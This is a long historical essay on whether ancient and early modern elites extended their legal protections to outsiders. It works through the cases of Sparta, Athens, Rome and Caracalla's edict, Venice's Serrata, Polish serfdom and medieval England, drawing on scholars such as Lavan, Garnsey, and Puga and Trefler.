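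ACOUP's *Collections* (2019), a historian's blog, emphasises that contemporaries could see it happening. Ober and Weingast think that reform would have required redistributing land, and that too many citizens were gaining from expulsions to allow it. Later events suggest that law among the elite was itself an obstacle. When King Agis IV tried to cancel debts and redivide the land in the 240s BC, the ephors had him executed. Cleomenes III, who later took up the same cause, killed four of the five ephors before he redistributed land and made some perioikoi citizens.

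### How oligarchs policed one another

Many other Greek cities were oligarchies, in which a property test limited office to perhaps the richest 10 to 15 per cent of citizen men (Matthew Simonton, *The ancient origins of oligarchy*). In *Classical Greek Oligarchy* (2017), Simonton argues that such regimes arose as a reaction to democracy. Their members needed institutions to control one another as well as the poor.

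The ancient historian P. J. Rhodes (2017), in *Matthew Simonton*, a review of Simonton's book, lists the methods oligarchs used to keep order among themselves and control the poor. Secret ballots let members safely vote against a powerful colleague, and limits on luxury reduced rivalry. Officials settled quarrels early, away from the heated speeches of a public court, and the rest of the group could unite to exile a member who seemed dangerous. To manage the poor, oligarchs avoided abusing them in public, paid informers and admitted a few ambitious men to their own ranks.

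Simonton finds that these regimes often fell when one oligarch broke ranks and asked the people for support against the others. Democracy in Athens began in much the same way. Quarrels within the elite could therefore bring outsiders in, and much of the law that oligarchs made for themselves was meant to prevent such quarrels. It was a substitute for extending rights rather than a step towards it. The evidence is weaker than for Athens, and Rhodes complains that Simonton sometimes takes his examples from tyrannies and treats theoretical remarks as descriptions of practice. In *Sōphrōn Eunomia* (2026), Simonton describes the oligarchs' claim that they upheld the rule of law better than democracies did, because nobody could appeal against their officials' decisions.

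### Solon and the citizen courts

Around 600 BC, Athens had no national army, and powerful families raised their own soldiers. Creditors could enslave Athenians who did not repay them, and sold some abroad. After long strife between rich and poor, both sides accepted the nobleman Solon as arbitrator in 594 BC. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, a history from Aristotle's school, he banned loans secured on the borrower's person, let anyone prosecute on behalf of an injured party, and allowed appeals to a court of citizens. *Law and Economic Growth in Ancient Athens* (Harris, 2022) rejects the common claim that Solon also ended debt bondage, in which a debtor works off what he owes. Solon's ban on these loans protected only Athenians, and the historian Moses Finley argued that it led rich landowners to buy foreign slaves instead.

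A tyranny followed Solon, and its fall in 510 BC set off a contest between aristocrats. One of them brought ordinary people into his coalition, and in 508 BC all native men became citizens. Threats from Sparta and then Persia kept rich and poor together, since the city needed both to survive. Large juries, drawn by lot from citizens over 30, decided cases that any citizen could bring. Citizens elected the generals every year and deposed several famous ones. In the fourth century BC, Athens placed its written laws above ordinary votes of the assembly, and citizens could change a law only after a hearing in which appointed speakers defended the existing one.

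Athens had one law that also protected many people who were not citizens. It punished hubris, the deliberate humiliation of another person, whether the victim was free or enslaved, male or female, adult or child. An anonymous critic of the democracy, known as the Old Oligarch, explained that poor Athenians looked like slaves and foreigners, so a man free to hit a slave would sometimes hit a citizen by mistake. Ober and Weingast (2013) accept much of this explanation in *Is Development Uniquely Modern?*. But only citizens could bring the charge, so an enslaved victim depended on a citizen willing to go to court.

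### Did Athens reach the doorstep?

In the mid-fourth century BC Athens reformed its lawsuits over sea trade. The jury now had to decide only whether someone had broken a written contract, which left less room for speeches about a litigant's origins or character. Foreigners could bring these cases, and so, probably, could slaves, some of whom worked in banks and handled large sums. Harris objects that foreigners had been using Athenian courts since the fifth century BC. If he is right, the reform was smaller than it looks, and mostly narrowed the jury's question and brought cases to trial within a month.

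Ober and Weingast attribute the reform to Athens's need for revenue. The city had lost its empire and its tribute in the war against Sparta that ended in 404 BC. Harbour taxes were the least contentious replacement, and they grew with trade. In his pamphlet *Revenues*, Xenophon proposed prizes for the officials who settled merchants' disputes most fairly and quickly. The city also employed testers who checked silver coins free for any trader, and it gave merchants from Cyprus land for a temple.

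North, Wallis and Weingast had placed Athens at the doorstep stage, but Ober and Weingast argue that it went partly beyond it. Their evidence includes elected generals, a governing council whose members changed every year, associations with permanent charters, and laws on hubris and trade. *Is development uniquely modern?* (Carugati, Ober and Weingast 2019), the published version of the argument, adds that Athens did this without a strong central government or liberal democratic institutions. The case matters because the original theory drew on Britain, France and the United States, where industry and modern science might explain the same changes.

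Whether Athens extended its law beyond the elite depends on who counts as elite. If the elite were the rich, Athens extended legal equality to tens of thousands of poorer men. But the city needed those men to row its warships. If the elite were all the men the city relied on to fight, the democracy was mainly law among a very large elite, and only the protections for outsiders count as extension.

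Those protections were narrow. About 30,000 citizen men lived among some 250,000 people, so roughly one resident in eight could vote or sit on a jury. A woman needed a male guardian to act for her in court. Slaves numbered 80,000 by a common estimate, and in most cases a court would accept their evidence only under torture. *Slavery and Athens' economic efflorescence* (2019) uses the example of flour milling to argue that slave labour helped produce the prosperity that Ober and Weingast partly attribute to open institutions. Under an identity rule, resident foreigners could not own land unless the assembly granted them the right by name. In 451 BC, when citizenship brought a share in the profits of empire, the Athenians narrowed it to people with two Athenian parents. Athens seems to have met the doorstep conditions, but the case that it had gone much further is weak.

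### What outsiders could withhold

Because a foreign merchant could take his grain to another harbour, he got a fair hearing about his contract, though he still had no vote. Oligarchs could probably see the advantage of fair hearings too, since Harris notes that oligarchies in Corinth and Aegina also developed their ports.

Some Athenian slaves had weaker leverage over their masters. The Old Oligarch remarked that a slave who ran a business would manage the money badly if he lived in fear. Tridimas (2023) argues more generally, in *Choice of slavery institutions in Ancient Greece*, that masters treat slaves less harshly when the work needs care and rely on fear when it needs only effort. Slaves in the silver mines lacked this leverage. More than 20,000 slaves ran away during the war with Sparta, which hurt Athens but did not change the law for those who stayed.

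Outsiders gained more through military service, if the city rewarded them at once. In 406 BC Athens was short of rowers, and it freed slaves who fought in the fleet. Three years later, foreigners and slaves helped to overthrow a Spartan-backed oligarchy that had executed more than 1,500 people. The democratic leader Thrasybulus proposed citizenship for those who had fought, but by then the fighting was over and the outsiders had no bargaining power left. Another politician challenged the decree as illegal, and it failed.

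Sparta's helots posed a constant threat of revolt. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich respond to such a threat by making payments to the poor, but the model leaves out repression, which Sparta preferred. After an earthquake in the 460s BC, rebels held a mountain in Messenia for years but won only safe passage out of the country. On Cartledge's view, only the state could free helots, so they could not bargain with individual masters, though the historian David Lewis argues that citizens owned them privately. As citizens grew scarce, the state freed some helots to serve in the army. But Thucydides reports that the Spartans once invited helots who had served well to come forward to be freed, then secretly killed about 2,000 of them. Some historians doubt the story.

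Helots gained freedom on a large scale when a Theban army entered Spartan territory after Leuctra and freed the Messenians in 370/369 BC. The Messenians got their own city and laws, and never came under the law that Spartan citizens had shared. The helots of Laconia, closer to Sparta, remained in bondage. In the 220s BC, Cleomenes needed money for a war against Macedon and let them buy their freedom, and about 6,000 could pay.

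## Rome: citizenship extended to almost all free people, then divided again by rank

Athens rarely made new citizens. Rome began with a more closed ruling group but kept admitting outsiders, and in AD 212 an emperor gave citizenship to almost every free person from northern Britain to Syria. By then, though, Roman judges were sending poor men to the mines for crimes that brought rich men only temporary exile.

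### Soldiers who refused to march

Around 509 BC the Romans expelled their last king. The new republic's elite were the patricians, a closed group of families who held the priesthoods and most of the high offices. They also controlled the legal procedures, which were unpublished. Everyone else was a plebeian, including some rich people.

The historian Livy writes that in 494 BC plebeian soldiers, many of them deep in debt, refused to march and camped on a hill outside the city. Rome fought its neighbours almost every year and needed plebeian infantry, so the patricians had to negotiate. The plebeians gained their own officials, the tribunes, who could block a magistrate's order. Plebeians also swore to kill anyone who harmed a tribune, so the concession did not depend on patrician goodwill.

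In 451–450 BC a commission wrote down the law in the Twelve Tables. Patrician judges could no longer rely on rules that nobody else could check, but the rules were harsh. A creditor could keep a defaulting debtor in chains and, after sixty days, sell him abroad. The tables also banned marriage between patricians and plebeians, until the plebeians got the ban repealed about five years later.

Other protections took longer. Livy reports three separate laws that let a citizen appeal to the people when a magistrate ordered his flogging or execution, but many historians trust only the last, from 300 BC. That law called it wicked for a magistrate to ignore an appeal but set no penalty. Livy dates the end of debt bondage to 326 BC, although courts could still hand a debtor over to his creditor after a judgment. In 287 BC, after the plebeians withdrew from the city again over debt, a new law made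 plebiscites, the resolutions of the plebeian assembly, binding on patricians too.

The plebeians' leverage was that they could refuse military service, and constant war let them use it repeatedly. But their leaders also had their own interests. In 367 BC two tribunes combined debt relief and limits on landholding with a proposal to open the consulship, the highest office, to plebeians. According to Livy, the voters wanted the economic measures and cared little for the consulship, so the tribunes refused to let them vote on the proposals separately. Rich plebeian families then joined the patricians in a new nobility. Livy wrote more than 400 years after the first withdrawal, and the details of that event are doubtful, but the laws of the later fourth and third centuries BC are better attested.

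### Allies who fought for citizenship

By the second century BC Rome controlled Italy largely through treaties with allies, who supplied about half of its soldiers, and often more, but could not vote in Rome or appeal against a Roman magistrate. The reformer Gaius Gracchus told of a consul's wife who wanted to use the men's baths at Teanum, an allied town. When the staff did not clear them quickly enough, the consul had the town's own magistrate stripped and beaten. In 125 BC another consul proposed to offer the allies citizenship, or only the right of appeal if they preferred to keep their own city's citizenship. The Senate, the council of former magistrates, sidelined him.

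In 91 BC an assassin killed the tribune Livius Drusus, who had also proposed citizenship for the allies, and many of them revolted. Historians disagree about their aim. Some rebels may have wanted independence, since they founded a state called Italia and issued coins that showed a bull goring a wolf. Rome gained the upper hand in this Social War (from *socii*, allies) only after offering citizenship, in 90 BC, to communities that had stayed loyal or laid down their arms. Most of the fighting had ended by 88 BC, but the Samnites of the southern mountains held out longer. Ando's *Sovereignty, Territoriality and Universalism in the Aftermath of Caracalla* cites an ancient report that they would make peace only in return for citizenship and their property. Even so, the Romans described the grant as a favour to people who had surrendered.

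Roman assemblies voted by group, and the government at first put the new Italian citizens into a few groups whose votes would seldom matter. In 88 BC a tribune who needed Italian support spread them across all the groups. The general Sulla, who lost a military command through the tribune's laws, marched his army on Rome and cancelled those laws. Sulla's enemies restored the wider distribution, and he later promised to respect it. Each faction had found it too dangerous to let its rivals win the Italians' support. The census counted about 394,000 citizens in 115 BC and about 900,000 in 70 BC.

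The Italians won the vote as the assemblies were losing power. Sulla's march on Rome showed other generals that an army could overrule the assemblies, and by 30 BC the future emperor Augustus controlled all the armies. His successor moved elections to the Senate in AD 14.

### Who was a citizen before 212

Citizenship still offered legal protection. Officials were not supposed to beat a citizen without trial, and he could appeal against a death sentence. In the New Testament, an officer in Jerusalem calls off the flogging of the apostle Paul after Paul says he is a citizen.

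A provincial could earn Roman citizenship by serving 25 years in the army's auxiliary units or by holding office in certain towns. Emperors also granted it to individuals and whole cities, and slaves whom citizens formally freed usually became citizens. In *The Army and the Spread of Roman Citizenship* (2019), the historian Myles Lavan estimates that military service gave citizenship to between 0.9 and 1.6 million soldiers and children between AD 14 and 212. Service still earned rights, but men earned them individually and on terms the emperor set. In 140, for example, the government stopped giving citizenship to the existing children of auxiliary veterans.

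Lavan (2016), in *The Spread of Roman Citizenship, 14-212 CE*, combined these routes in a model of the provincial population with about forty inputs, such as the size of the army and the share of slaves who were freed. He set the lowest and highest values he thought possible for each uncertain input, then ran the model 50,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges. In the median run, 23 per cent of free provincials were citizens in 212, and 95 per cent of runs gave a share between 15 and 33 per cent. With every input at its most extreme value, the share could be as low as 7 or as high as 85 per cent.

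The narrower range depends on Lavan's judgement of what is possible for each input, which nobody can check against a census. But he chose assumptions that tend to overstate the number of citizens, so his main conclusion, that at least two thirds of free provincials still lacked citizenship, looks fairly safe. His model also shows the spread of citizenship slowing during the second century. *Quantifying the spread of Roman citizenship in the province of Asia* (Lavan 2021) argues that in many cities of that wealthy province the share of citizens may even have fallen.

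### Why Caracalla gave it to everyone

The emperor Caracalla issued his edict in 212 or early 213. The senator and historian Cassius Dio, who knew him, says Caracalla wanted more people to pay the taxes that fell only on citizens. Ando rejects this explanation as unconvincing in itself and at odds with the reason Caracalla gave. That reason is known from a damaged papyrus with a Greek text of the edict, which a German university library bought in 1901. In it Caracalla thanks the immortal gods, apparently for saving his life, and presents the grant as a way to honour them. He also had good reason to seek popularity, because he had recently had his brother and co-emperor Geta killed, claiming that Geta had plotted against him.

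If, as Lavan estimates, only about a quarter of free provincials were citizens before the edict and the spread of citizenship was slowing, the edict was a sharp break. His figures count strongly against the view, once held by many historians, that the edict needed little explanation because it completed a long and accelerating process.

No surviving source connects Caracalla's edict of 212 with a revolt or a demand from the provinces. The plebeians and the Italians had won rights because Rome needed their soldiers, but the people who gained citizenship under the edict had nothing comparable to withhold. If Cassius Dio was right, the emperor wanted their money, but he already taxed provincials without making them citizens. The edict is therefore an exception to the pattern in which outsiders gain rights through leverage. The new citizens also had no obvious way to insist that their status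 bring them real rights.

### Two scales of punishment

Roman judges had long treated people of rank more gently. Garnsey (1968), in *Why Penalties Become Harsher*, notes that under the Republic, defendants facing the death penalty could usually escape into exile, but that every known example is a senator. The emperors turned such habits into law. A procedure in which one judge ran the trial and chose the punishment replaced the older criminal courts, which had juries and penalties set by statute.

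The emperor Hadrian (117–138) set penalties that varied by rank for moving a neighbour's boundary stones, in a ruling translated in *Society in the Roman World* (Sherk, 1988). He assumed that a man of higher rank did it to take land, and set a period of banishment. A lower-ranking man who did it for someone else got two years of hard labour. For capital crimes such as murder, judges commonly deported people of rank and sent the rest to the mines or executed them, sometimes by fire or wild beasts. A man sent to the mines served for life, branded and in chains, and had the legal status of a slave.

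Lawyers came to call the favoured group *honestiores*, the more honourable, and the rest *humiliores*, the humbler, but they never defined the line precisely. The *honestiores* included senators, equestrians (the wealthy order just below them) and city councillors, and usually soldiers, veterans and their children. Around the early third century the jurist Macer wrote that slaves were punished like humble free people. Garnsey notes that one would expect him to compare humble free people to slaves instead.

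Many who applied these rules thought them just. In a letter discussed in *Social Status, Legal Status and Legal Privilege* (Taylor 2016), the senator Pliny congratulates a governor in Spain on preserving distinctions of rank in court. Pliny writes that once a judge confuses the ranks, "nothing is more unequal than the resulting equality".

These were impersonal rules in Wallis's terms, and the groups they protected were the ones an emperor needed. City councillors collected taxes and ran local government, and soldiers kept him in power. According to Dio, Caracalla's father Septimius Severus told his sons on his deathbed to enrich the soldiers and despise everyone else. Lavan's figures for the units in service imply an army and fleet of between 400,000 and 500,000 men, fewer than one in every hundred inhabitants. When Rome was a small city at war, the government needed most free men to fight.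 Once the army was professional, offending ordinary people was far less dangerous.

Garnsey also blames weak policing. Governors caught few criminals, so they tried to deter the rest with harsh punishments. He thinks a growing shortage of slave labour may have encouraged sentences to the mines. The judges came from the privileged group and had little reason to object.

### Did universal citizenship empty the status?

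The legal division by rank is at least seventy years older than the edict. Historians disagree about how much poor citizens had already lost. Garnsey thinks their treatment had fallen close to that of free foreigners during the first century AD. Under the Republic, magistrates could beat only non-citizens, but under the emperors they regularly beat humble citizens too. Around 177 the governor at Lyon sent a citizen named Attalus to the wild beasts along with non-citizen Christians.

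Lavan replies that most of the evidence comes from legal collections of the fifth and sixth centuries. Their editors copied only what was still useful, and by then rules separating citizens from foreigners were nearly irrelevant. He thinks the exemptions of the honestiores were an extra privilege, and that other citizens kept their protection against summary violence and their right of appeal. His caution is fair for the second century, but Garnsey's evidence of routine beatings largely holds for the years around and after 212, by which time nearly everyone who suffered them was a citizen.

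The formal protection never disappeared. The Digest, a collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian published in 533, still includes a law of Augustus's time against magistrates who kill or flog a citizen despite an appeal, but it also prescribes beatings for humble people. Citizens kept equal status on paper while officials treated them unequally, as in the American South after Reconstruction. The historian Ramsay MacMullen finds judges in trial records of the early fourth century asking defendants about their social condition.

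Universal citizenship still had value because it let new citizens use Roman private law, for instance to make a Roman will, though Ando notes that some forms of Roman ownership did not apply to provincial land for another three centuries. Kantor (2021), in *Citizenships and Jurisdictions*, argues that people also went on using the rights of their own cities, and that rank never fully replaced these. In 251 a Christian on trial before the governor of Asia reportedly still called himself a citizen of Thyatira. The edict mainly harmed poor people who had already been citizens, because they lost the one legal distinction that had set them above their neighbours.

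### What slaves could claim

None of these extensions included slaves. The jurist Ulpian and Dio both wrote that Caracalla had made "everyone" a Roman, and Ando thinks neither mentioned the exception because slaves counted for so little. A slave could not marry, own property or sue in his own name. The Twelve Tables set compensation at 300 coins for breaking a free man's bone and 150 for breaking a slave's.

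Rome stood out for giving citizenship to freed slaves, and King Philip V of Macedon cited this when he urged the Greek city of Larisa to copy the Romans. Masters used the hope of freedom to get slaves to work willingly, but nobody knows how many were freed. Lavan thinks anywhere from 10 to 75 per cent could have been freed by the age of 60.

Emperors and lawmakers also restricted masters. The Petronian law, probably from the early first century AD, required a master to get a judge's consent before sending a slave to the beasts. In the second century Antoninus Pius made masters liable for killing their slaves without cause. He also ordered hearings for slaves who took refuge from cruelty at a temple or an emperor's statue, and allowed the governor to force their sale. Garnsey notes that Pius was partly repeating older rules, presumably because masters had ignored them. He suspects that such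 measures also protected masters, by making their slaves less likely to kill them. If a slave killed his master, the law required the torture and execution of the slaves who had been in the house. In AD 61 the Senate upheld this rule against 400 slaves of one murdered official, although crowds protested. Revolt brought slaves no legal gains. After the army defeated Spartacus in 71 BC, it crucified about 6,000 captured rebels.

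### Promises that died with the emperor

North, Wallis and Weingast contrast the emperors, who could not bind their successors, with the Republic, whose offices and Senate outlasted the people who served in them. Brennan observes in *Power and Process under the Republican "Constitution"* that the Republic had no written constitution but did have "remarkably tenacious continuing institutions".

The biographer Suetonius says that emperors after Tiberius treated their predecessors' grants as void unless they renewed each one, until Titus confirmed them all in a single edict in AD 79. The elite could not rely even on a living emperor's word. In 193 Septimius Severus swore not to execute senators and had the Senate pass a decree to that effect. He soon put to death the senator who had drafted it, and after a civil war in 197 he executed 29 more.

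General rules survived an emperor's death better than personal favours did. Soldiers murdered Caracalla in 217, and senators hated his memory, but nobody revoked his citizenship edict. Jurists went on citing Hadrian's rulings long after he died. North and colleagues themselves count the empire among the natural states that stayed stable for centuries. So an emperor's inability to bind his successors explains the insecurity of senators better than it explains the losses of the poor. The poor remained citizens under every later emperor, but the judges who decided what rights citizenship carried did not need their support.

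People of rank kept their lighter penalties longer, but their protection also shrank. In the fourth century emperors extended the death penalty for the upper orders to crimes such as simple homicide and adultery. In 316 Constantine allowed judges to torture city councillors in cases of forgery. Later emperors exempted only the leading councillors from torture, and repeatedly passed laws to stop the others from leaving their posts.

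## Venice and Poland-Lithuania: nobles' republics that did not extend their law

The nobles of Venice and of Poland-Lithuania controlled their rulers much better than Roman senators did, since an emperor could put senators to death whatever he had sworn to them. For centuries, these nobles elected the head of state, limited his powers in writing and had courts that protected them from him. But Venice shut most newcomers out of its ruling group from 1297, and Polish nobles took the serfs on their estates out of the king's courts.

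### Merchants who tied the doge's hands

In the two centuries before 1032, every doge, or ruler, of Venice was related to another doge. In 1032 a silk merchant won the office after a revolt, and from then on doges no longer chose their own successors. In 1172 a crowd murdered the doge after his fleet came home in disarray from a failed expedition. The leading families then set up an elected parliament, the Great Council. Each new doge swore a public oath listing what he could not do, such as seize state property or preside over a case against himself, and the council added to the list at every election. From 1268 the council's members chose the doge through alternating rounds of lots and nominations.

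Venice's elite were the families with seats in the Great Council, later known as patricians. The law bound both them and the doge. In 1355 the Council of Ten, a tribunal for crimes against the state, had Doge Marin Falier beheaded for plotting to overthrow the Great Council. But the Ten met in secret, and in the fourteenth century as few as twenty families controlled it.

### How trade opened the council

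The economists Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, argue that long-distance trade explains both the rise of this system and its closing. Their account starts with the *colleganza*, a contract in which an investor who stayed in Venice put up the money and a travelling merchant took the goods overseas. The investor usually bore any loss and received three quarters of any profit, and the merchant kept the rest. A young man with no capital could therefore get rich if he survived a few voyages.

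Zaccaria Stagnario, the grandson of a freed slave, took 300 pounds of another man's money to Constantinople in 1199. By 1207 he was an investor himself and held office in the Venetian colony there.

Puga and Trefler tested whether such men reached the Great Council by collecting 8,178 names from its surviving membership lists for 1261 to 1296 and grouping them into families. In the early 1260s, 162 families held seats, and 21 of them had half the seats. By the mid-1290s, 47 of the 162 had dropped out, and 50 new families held 13 per cent of the seats. Many newcomers appear in trading contracts. Some old families lost ground, such as the Falier, who fell from sixth place to seventeenth.

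### How the council closed

The established families responded with a series of laws known as the *Serrata*, or closing. Under a law of February 1297, anyone who had sat in the council in the previous four years kept his place if 12 of the 40 members of a smaller council approved. Other candidates faced harder tests, which later laws tightened. By 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had done so. The rate at which families left the council fell from 1.2 per cent a year to about 0.14 per cent after 1323.

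The closing also enlarged the council, from about 415 members to around 950. Of the 257 families with seats in 1323, 107 had held none in 1293–96. Some historians, including Frederic Lane, therefore saw the reform mainly as a way to calm rivalry by bringing more families in. Puga and Trefler think the insiders were buying off people who could have overthrown them. Armed opponents tried to force their way back into power in 1300 and 1310, although historians disagree about whether the closing was their main grievance.

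Their model explains why the council might grow before it shut others out of trade. Suppose that council families fight three times as effectively as other people, because they control the state's weapons, and that half the population is poor. Closing the council angers people of middling wealth who hoped to enter, but the poor, who had no immediate prospect of a seat, stay out of the fight. The council is then safe once its families make up an eighth of the population, since 3 × 12.5 matches the 37.5 per cent in the middle. Closing trade also hurts the poor, who could have worked as travelling merchants, so the council would face everyone else. It must therefore double its share to a quarter of the population before closing trade, since 3 × 25 matches the other 75 per cent.

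These shares are illustrative and much larger than the real Venetian nobility. Puga and Trefler designed the model around events they already knew, so its agreement with those events is weak evidence for it.

Trade closed to commoners (people from families without council seats) soon after the council did. A law of 1324 forbade merchants to ship goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Over the same decade the state took over the armed galleys that carried spices, silk and bullion, and rented them out at auctions in which only nobles could bid. Puga and Trefler found 381 surviving *colleganza* contracts. Commoners took part in 51 per cent of those from 1241–61, 27 per cent from 1310–23, and only one of the 34 from 1324–42.

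This evidence is weaker than it looks. No contracts survive from 1262 to 1309, and one notary drew up all 34 of the late ones. The fairest comparison is with his own earlier work. Commoners took part in 7 of his 44 earlier contracts and 1 of the 34 late ones. If those eight contracts had been spread at random across the two periods, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of finding one or none in the later period. The contracts are therefore evidence of exclusion but not proof. The auction rule is clearer evidence, because it barred commoners from bidding for the most profitable routes, though they could still trade in bulk goods elsewhere.

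Closure also increased inequality among the nobles. Wealthy families began to finance whole galleys through brothers and in-laws, and partnerships between strangers declined. From 1495 to 1529, 30 people from 17 families owned 38 per cent of all galley shares. Poorer nobles lacked this capital but could vote, and in 1367, on the fifth attempt, they won a law that required the Great Council to approve candidates for government jobs. Rich patrons had been giving these jobs to their own relatives and clients. Poorer nobles also pressed for exact rules about who counted as noble, to keep these relatives out of the nobility. Equal treatment among nobles thus gave the poorer ones a reason to keep a strict line between nobles and commoners.

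### Courts for people without seats

Venetians excluded from the Great Council were still covered by the city's civil statutes, which were written down from the thirteenth century. A shopkeeper could sue over a debt or a broken contract before the judges of *Petizion*, who heard commercial cases. Other courts dealt with property, dowries and disputes involving foreigners. State attorneys called *avogadori* could prosecute nobles and take appeals to higher courts. Guild members could take disputes about their trades to a separate magistracy.

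Nobles were the judges in these courts, and it is hard to establish how often a commoner won against a noble. Commoners had no say in statutes such as the law of 1324. But a commoner had his own legal personality, which a Polish serf lacked in dealings with his lord.

Venice's nobility sometimes admitted new members in return for money or service. In 1381 it accepted a group of families that had contributed heavily to the war against Genoa, and from the 1640s it sold entry for about 100,000 ducats to help fund a war over Crete. As in Massachusetts banking, the government wanted money that outsiders had. But in Venice the buyers joined the privileged group, and the rules for everyone else did not change.

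### The liberties of the Polish nobles

The Polish elite was the *szlachta*, a hereditary nobility that made up about 6 to 10 per cent of the population. Some nobles owned dozens of villages and others ploughed their own fields, but they were equal in law. In the 1430s the king promised not to imprison a landed noble without a court judgment, unless the noble was caught committing a serious crime. A law of 1505 required the consent of the senate and the nobles' deputies in parliament, the *Sejm*, for any new law.

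These rights spread from Polish to Lithuanian nobles. Lithuania shared a monarch with Poland, and Polish Freedom's *Union of Lublin* (2022) describes how Lithuanian nobles came to support a closer union because they wanted the political rights of their Polish counterparts. The two countries formed a single commonwealth in 1569. From 1573 the nobles elected every king, and each king had to accept standing articles that released the nobles from obedience if he broke the articles. In 1578 the king also transferred most appeals to a new tribunal, and the nobles elected its lay judges each year.

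Parliament worked by unanimous consent. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session by objecting, which cancelled everything the session had already passed. This rule, the *liberum veto*, was meant to protect each noble from the other nobles and from the king. But it let a magnate (one of the richest nobles) or a foreign ambassador stop all legislation by paying one deputy. Under King Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one parliament passed any laws. The veto also made it nearly impossible to reform the position of the serfs, since one unwilling landlord could block it.

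### How serfs lost the king's courts

Polish peasants had earlier had some access to royal justice. Łysiak (1965), in *Sądownictwo królewskie w sprawach chłopskich do połowy XVI w*, examined royal court records up to the mid-sixteenth century and found peasants suing nobles other than their own lords, and sometimes winning. In 1545 the court upheld an award of ten marks to two brothers against a nobleman whom they accused of imprisoning, torturing and killing their father. The nobleman had failed to appear. In many such cases the peasants' own lords may have helped them.

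Even in the early records, peasants rarely sued their own lords, and most such suits were about how much labour the lord could demand. In 1437 the court told an abbot not to burden some villagers more heavily than his predecessor had, but it also forbade them to summon him before the king's court again. Łysiak found almost no cases in which a peasant accused his own lord of assault or killing. Historians usually say that peasants lost the right to complain to the king about a private lord around 1518–21. In 1551 the royal court gave a village bailiff his post back after his lord had thrown him out, but refused him compensation, ruling that a subject could not win damages from his lord.

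The loss was therefore real but smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. Peasants on the crown's own estates could still bring complaints to a royal court. On private estates, according to Kaminski's *Neo-Serfdom in Poland-Lithuania*, the lord represented the state in all its functions.

The serfs still had leverage, because landlords depended on their work. Kaminski cites estimates that sixteen hectares farmed with serf labour earned a lord about 48 zlotys a year, but only about two and a half if let to a peasant. If his serfs ran away, the land was nearly worthless. Other landlords often helped serfs escape, so lords had reason to be careful. In Ukraine, where land was plentiful, some landowners offered settlers up to twenty years free of dues.

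Competition for workers improved some peasants' terms without giving them rights. A fourteenth-century Polish statute let a peasant leave a harsh lord if he paid a fine and a year's rent, and early runaways appeared in court as parties to the case. By the mid-fifteenth century, suits over who should have a runaway were almost entirely between lords, or between lords and towns. Konarski (2019), in *Legal Issues Related to the Flight of Peasants in Old Poland*, shows that the law treated flight as an offence.

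Nobles' self-government does not explain serfdom on its own. Kaminski points out that Russia had serfdom under a strong monarchy, while Venice, another nobles' republic, did not develop serfdom of the Polish kind. But the Polish constitution did remove the one authority that might have protected serfs from their lords.

Lords lost the power of life and death over serfs in 1768, when parliament made the deliberate killing of a serf a capital crime and moved capital trials to public courts. The same parliament, meeting under Russian pressure, declared the nobles' veto and their remaining authority over serfs to be permanent law. In 1776 parliament banned torture in every court that could pass a death sentence. *Jeszcze o konstytucji sejmu 1776 roku „Konwikcje w sprawach kryminalnych”* (Michalski 1996) traces the ban to a proposal by the king.

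### The constitution of 1791

Russia, Prussia and Austria annexed about a third of Poland-Lithuania's territory in 1772. Reformers concluded that the country needed a larger army and taxes to pay for it, and that the veto prevented both. In 1791 they passed a constitution at a session that many of its opponents missed. The constitution replaced the veto with majority voting and made the throne hereditary.

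The constitution of 1791 came with a law that extended some noble rights to propertied townspeople in royal towns. They gained protection from arrest without judgment, the right to buy landed estates, and a few representatives in parliament with a say on towns and trade. Serfs gained much less. The constitution placed them under the protection of the law and the government and made any agreement between a lord and his peasants binding on his heirs, but it did not free them or require lords to make such agreements. Another law took the vote in local assemblies from landless nobles, who often depended on magnates. The reformers were replacing birth with property as the test for political rights.

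The constitution lasted little more than a year. Magnates who wanted the old liberties back asked Russia for help, and its army invaded in 1792. Two years later the general Tadeusz Kościuszko led a rising against the occupiers and, needing recruits, promised serfs personal freedom and fewer days of forced labour. The promise lapsed when he was defeated, and the three neighbours divided what was left of the country in 1795.

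### Were the doorstep conditions enough?

Poland-Lithuania met the doorstep conditions only in part. Its law protected nobles well on paper, but a noble who won a case against a magnate might have to enforce the judgment with his own armed friends. Magnates kept private armies, and the commanders of the state's forces held office for life. Parliament lasted as an institution, but one deputy could undo months of its work. North and colleagues would expect a state with so little control over force to fail to open, as Poland-Lithuania did.

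Venice is the harder case for the theory. Its councils continued after their members died, and its public debt dated from the thirteenth century. The state owned its war galleys and hired its generals, one of whom it executed in 1432. Its military control weakened after 1500, as the families that ran the trading galleys increasingly evaded demands to lend them for war. Even so, Venice came close to meeting all three conditions for more than four centuries and never opened its ruling group to general entry. The Great Council voted to dissolve itself in 1797, when Napoleon's army was at the edge of the lagoon.

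The conditions are therefore not sufficient, as North and colleagues accept. Venice also counts against their expectation that secure law among elites will encourage dealings between strangers and so lead to wider access. Such dealings flourished in Venice before 1297, while newcomers could still rise, and the richest families went back to financing trade through relatives once their position was secure. Poland-Lithuania met fewer of the conditions, and its reforms of 1791 came when its nobles feared losing the country.

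## England: from the law of free landholders to general law

Medieval England treated its peasants much as Poland did. The king's courts protected free landholders, while unfree peasants, called villeins, had to seek justice in the court of the lord whose land they farmed. But the royal courts later began hearing cases from the villeins' successors, and by 1884 Parliament had given most men the vote. North, Wallis and Weingast rely on this history more than on any other. They put the medieval elite of nobles and gentry at 6,000 to 10,000 families, at most about 1 per cent of the population. Rich merchants and manufacturers later joined this elite.

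### Free men and villeins

In the twelfth century Henry II gave free tenants a quick way to recover land that someone had taken from them. Before this, a claimant might have to prove his right in a trial by battle. Under the new procedure, twelve neighbours decided only whether the claimant had been unjustly put out. If they said yes, he got the land back at once. Such actions protected lawful possession but did not settle ownership (Mulligan 2026). Henry probably also welcomed the income from his courts, which took business away from the lords.

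In 1215 rebel barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta. He promised not to imprison any free man or take his property except by the judgment of his equals or the law of the land. He also fixed the payment a baron's heir owed for his inheritance. Villeins, who were unfree peasants, got little beyond a rule that fines must not strip them of their means of farming. The pope annulled the charter within weeks, but later kings reissued it, including in 1225 in return for a tax. In 1354 Parliament extended the promise of lawful process to men of any "estate or condition", but a villein still could not sue his lord for his land in the king's courts.

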